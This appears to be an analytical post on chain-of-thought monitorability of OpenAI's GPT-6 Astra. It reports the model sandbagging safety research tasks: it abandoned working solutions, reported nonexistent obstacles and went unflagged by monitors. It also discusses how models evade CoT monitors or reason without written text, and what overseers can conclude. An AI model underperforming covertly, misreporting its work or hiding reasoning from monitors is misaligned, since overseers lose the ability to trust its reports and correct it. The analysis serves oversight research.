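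OpenAI found no sign that GPT-6 Astra can use unrelated text to hide reasoning it needs. If a harmful task requires written reasoning, a monitor therefore still has a good chance of detecting it. This protection weakens as the model becomes able to do more tasks without written reasoning. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the tasks it can do this way may now be about ten times as long as before.

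OpenAI is somewhat reassured that these worrying results come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, but a later finding makes this less reassuring. thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes OpenAI researchers who noticed that when they asked the model for help with safety research, it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. In most of these sessions, its reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and the monitors didn't flag the behaviour as misalignment.

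The researchers then built matched coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria when the task was presented as safety research, and about 16% when it was presented as capabilities work. Marcus Williams, one of the researchers, says there is no evidence that this difference was strategic. He thinks the model may treat such tasks as suspicious but avoid refusing them openly. Even if he is right, an overseer who relied on the reasoning would have missed a large change in the model's performance.

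In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's assessment that the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. OpenAI has promised not to accept further loss of monitorability beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. Gizmodo points out that OpenAI hasn't explained how it would define that limit.

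### Why reinforcement learning has lowered control in one study and raised it in another

The March 2026 CoT-Control study found that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards reduced controllability, a model's ability to control its chain of thought, by more than a factor of ten. In November, however, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase controllability. GPT-6 Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning, which OpenAI hadn't seen in its earlier models.

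These findings are compatible because they come from different models and probably from different mixtures of training. Length may explain part of the difference. Training on checkable answers often makes reasoning longer, which gives the model more chances to break a rule. A model with a 0.1% chance of breaking a rule at each token has a 37% chance of following it for 1,000 tokens and a 0.7% chance for 5,000. Training that shortens the reasoning would make a violation less likely. But length can't explain the whole difference between GPT-6 Astra and its predecessors, since OpenAI compared them at similar lengths.

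The strength of the underlying model is another likely factor. A weaker model needs its reasoning text to solve the problem, so it has little freedom to write that text in a prescribed way. A stronger model can solve more of the problem in its activations, which leaves the text free for other purposes. This explanation fits the ceramic mug example and OpenAI's observation that controllability rose with the ability to work without reasoning. It fits the physics example less well, because there the model obeyed the instruction while writing out its working.

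The training tasks may matter too. RLVR rewards the model for correct answers, whereas a frontier run can also reward it for following instructions. A model trained to follow instructions in general might also follow instructions about its reasoning. A later model trained on transcripts in which an earlier one followed such instructions could learn to do the same by imitation. OpenAI was still investigating the cause in September, so these explanations are hypotheses.

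OpenAI was fairly confident that direct grading of the reasoning wasn't the cause, and quite confident that architecture changes weren't either. If the tasks are the cause, a developer could change them in the next run, but if it's a stronger underlying model, the developer can't reverse the effect without giving up capability. Either way, knowing that a model went through RLVR isn't enough to predict its controllability, so someone has to measure it on the finished model.

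### Architecture and scale

The argument that a model must write its reasoning down assumes that its layers can't complete long calculations on their own. Developers can raise that limit. A looped transformer, for example, passes its intermediate results through some of the same layers several times before it writes the next token, so it can complete more successive steps without writing anything. GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses this design (draganover, 2026, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*).

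Better pretraining has a similar effect. Developers measure it by perplexity, which describes how uncertain a model is about the next token:

```
perplexity = exp( average of −log p(next token) )
```

A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. draganover collects evidence that models with lower perplexity after pretraining can later do more without written reasoning, which is consistent with OpenAI's November study. draganover wants every frontier laboratory to publish this relationship for its own models.

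In September, according to Gizmodo, OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak attributed GPT-6 Astra's lower monitorability to greater intelligence, not to architectural changes. The November study links some architectural changes to better performance without reasoning. This doesn't necessarily refute him, because such changes may explain little of the decline in one model, but it is a reason to ask about architecture.

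A looped architecture or low perplexity can make a model's reasoning less informative even if no reward was ever applied to that reasoning. An audit of graders would not reveal either one, so a training record that shows no reward on the reasoning can't establish that the model is monitorable.

### Which claims the evidence can support

How much an overseer can trust a clean chain of thought depends on how often the monitor catches the behaviour in question. Suppose 1% of episodes involve sabotage, and the monitor wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. If it catches 95% of the sabotage, the chance that an unflagged episode contains sabotage is about 0.05%. If it catches only 20%, the chance is about 0.8%, hardly better than the 1% an overseer would face without reading the reasoning. The training record and the tests together help an overseer judge which detection rate is closer to the truth.

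| Training record | Test results | What an overseer can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Developer doesn't state what graders read | None | An admission is a lead worth following; silence is very weak evidence |
| Graders penalised admissions of misbehaviour | High general monitorability score | Silence about that misbehaviour carries almost no weight |
| Small accidental exposure | Grader scores and monitorability score barely changed | Monitoring probably still works for the behaviours tested; rare admissions may have disappeared |
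| Thorough checks found no direct pressure | High monitorability score, but also high controllability or much success without reasoning | Monitoring can catch long, difficult plans; silence about easy misbehaviour is weak evidence |
| Thorough checks found no direct pressure | High score for the behaviour in question, low controllability, and failure on the task without reasoning | Silence is substantial evidence that the model didn't behave that way on that task |

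The tests should use the same reasoning effort as the deployed model. GPT-6 Astra's results are especially poor at medium effort, where it writes much less than its predecessor. A good score at high effort therefore wouldn't justify relying on monitoring at medium effort.

A record of direct pressure on the chain of thought needs a closer look if the reward favoured informative reasoning. Bakker and Anwar applied such a reward to models with undamaged reasoning, and monitors became better at predicting unsafe responses. For a model trained this way, a high score on behaviours that the reward didn't target would be good evidence that its reasoning can still be trusted, provided that controllability hadn't also risen.

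GPT-5.4 Thinking belongs in the third row. GPT-6 Astra doesn't qualify for the fourth, because its monitorability score has dropped and outsiders' only evidence that there was no significant direct pressure on its chain of thought is OpenAI's own statement. Admissions of misbehaviour in its chain of thought are still worth taking seriously, but an overseer should rely on its actions when the misbehaviour is easy enough to carry out without a written plan. Most of the open-weight models whose reports omit what their graders read belong in the first row until someone tests them.

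No row in the table justifies concluding that a model has no harmful aims just because it has never written about one. Remarks about harmful aims are optional, so training can easily remove them. If they were already rare, the monitorability tests would be unlikely to detect the loss.
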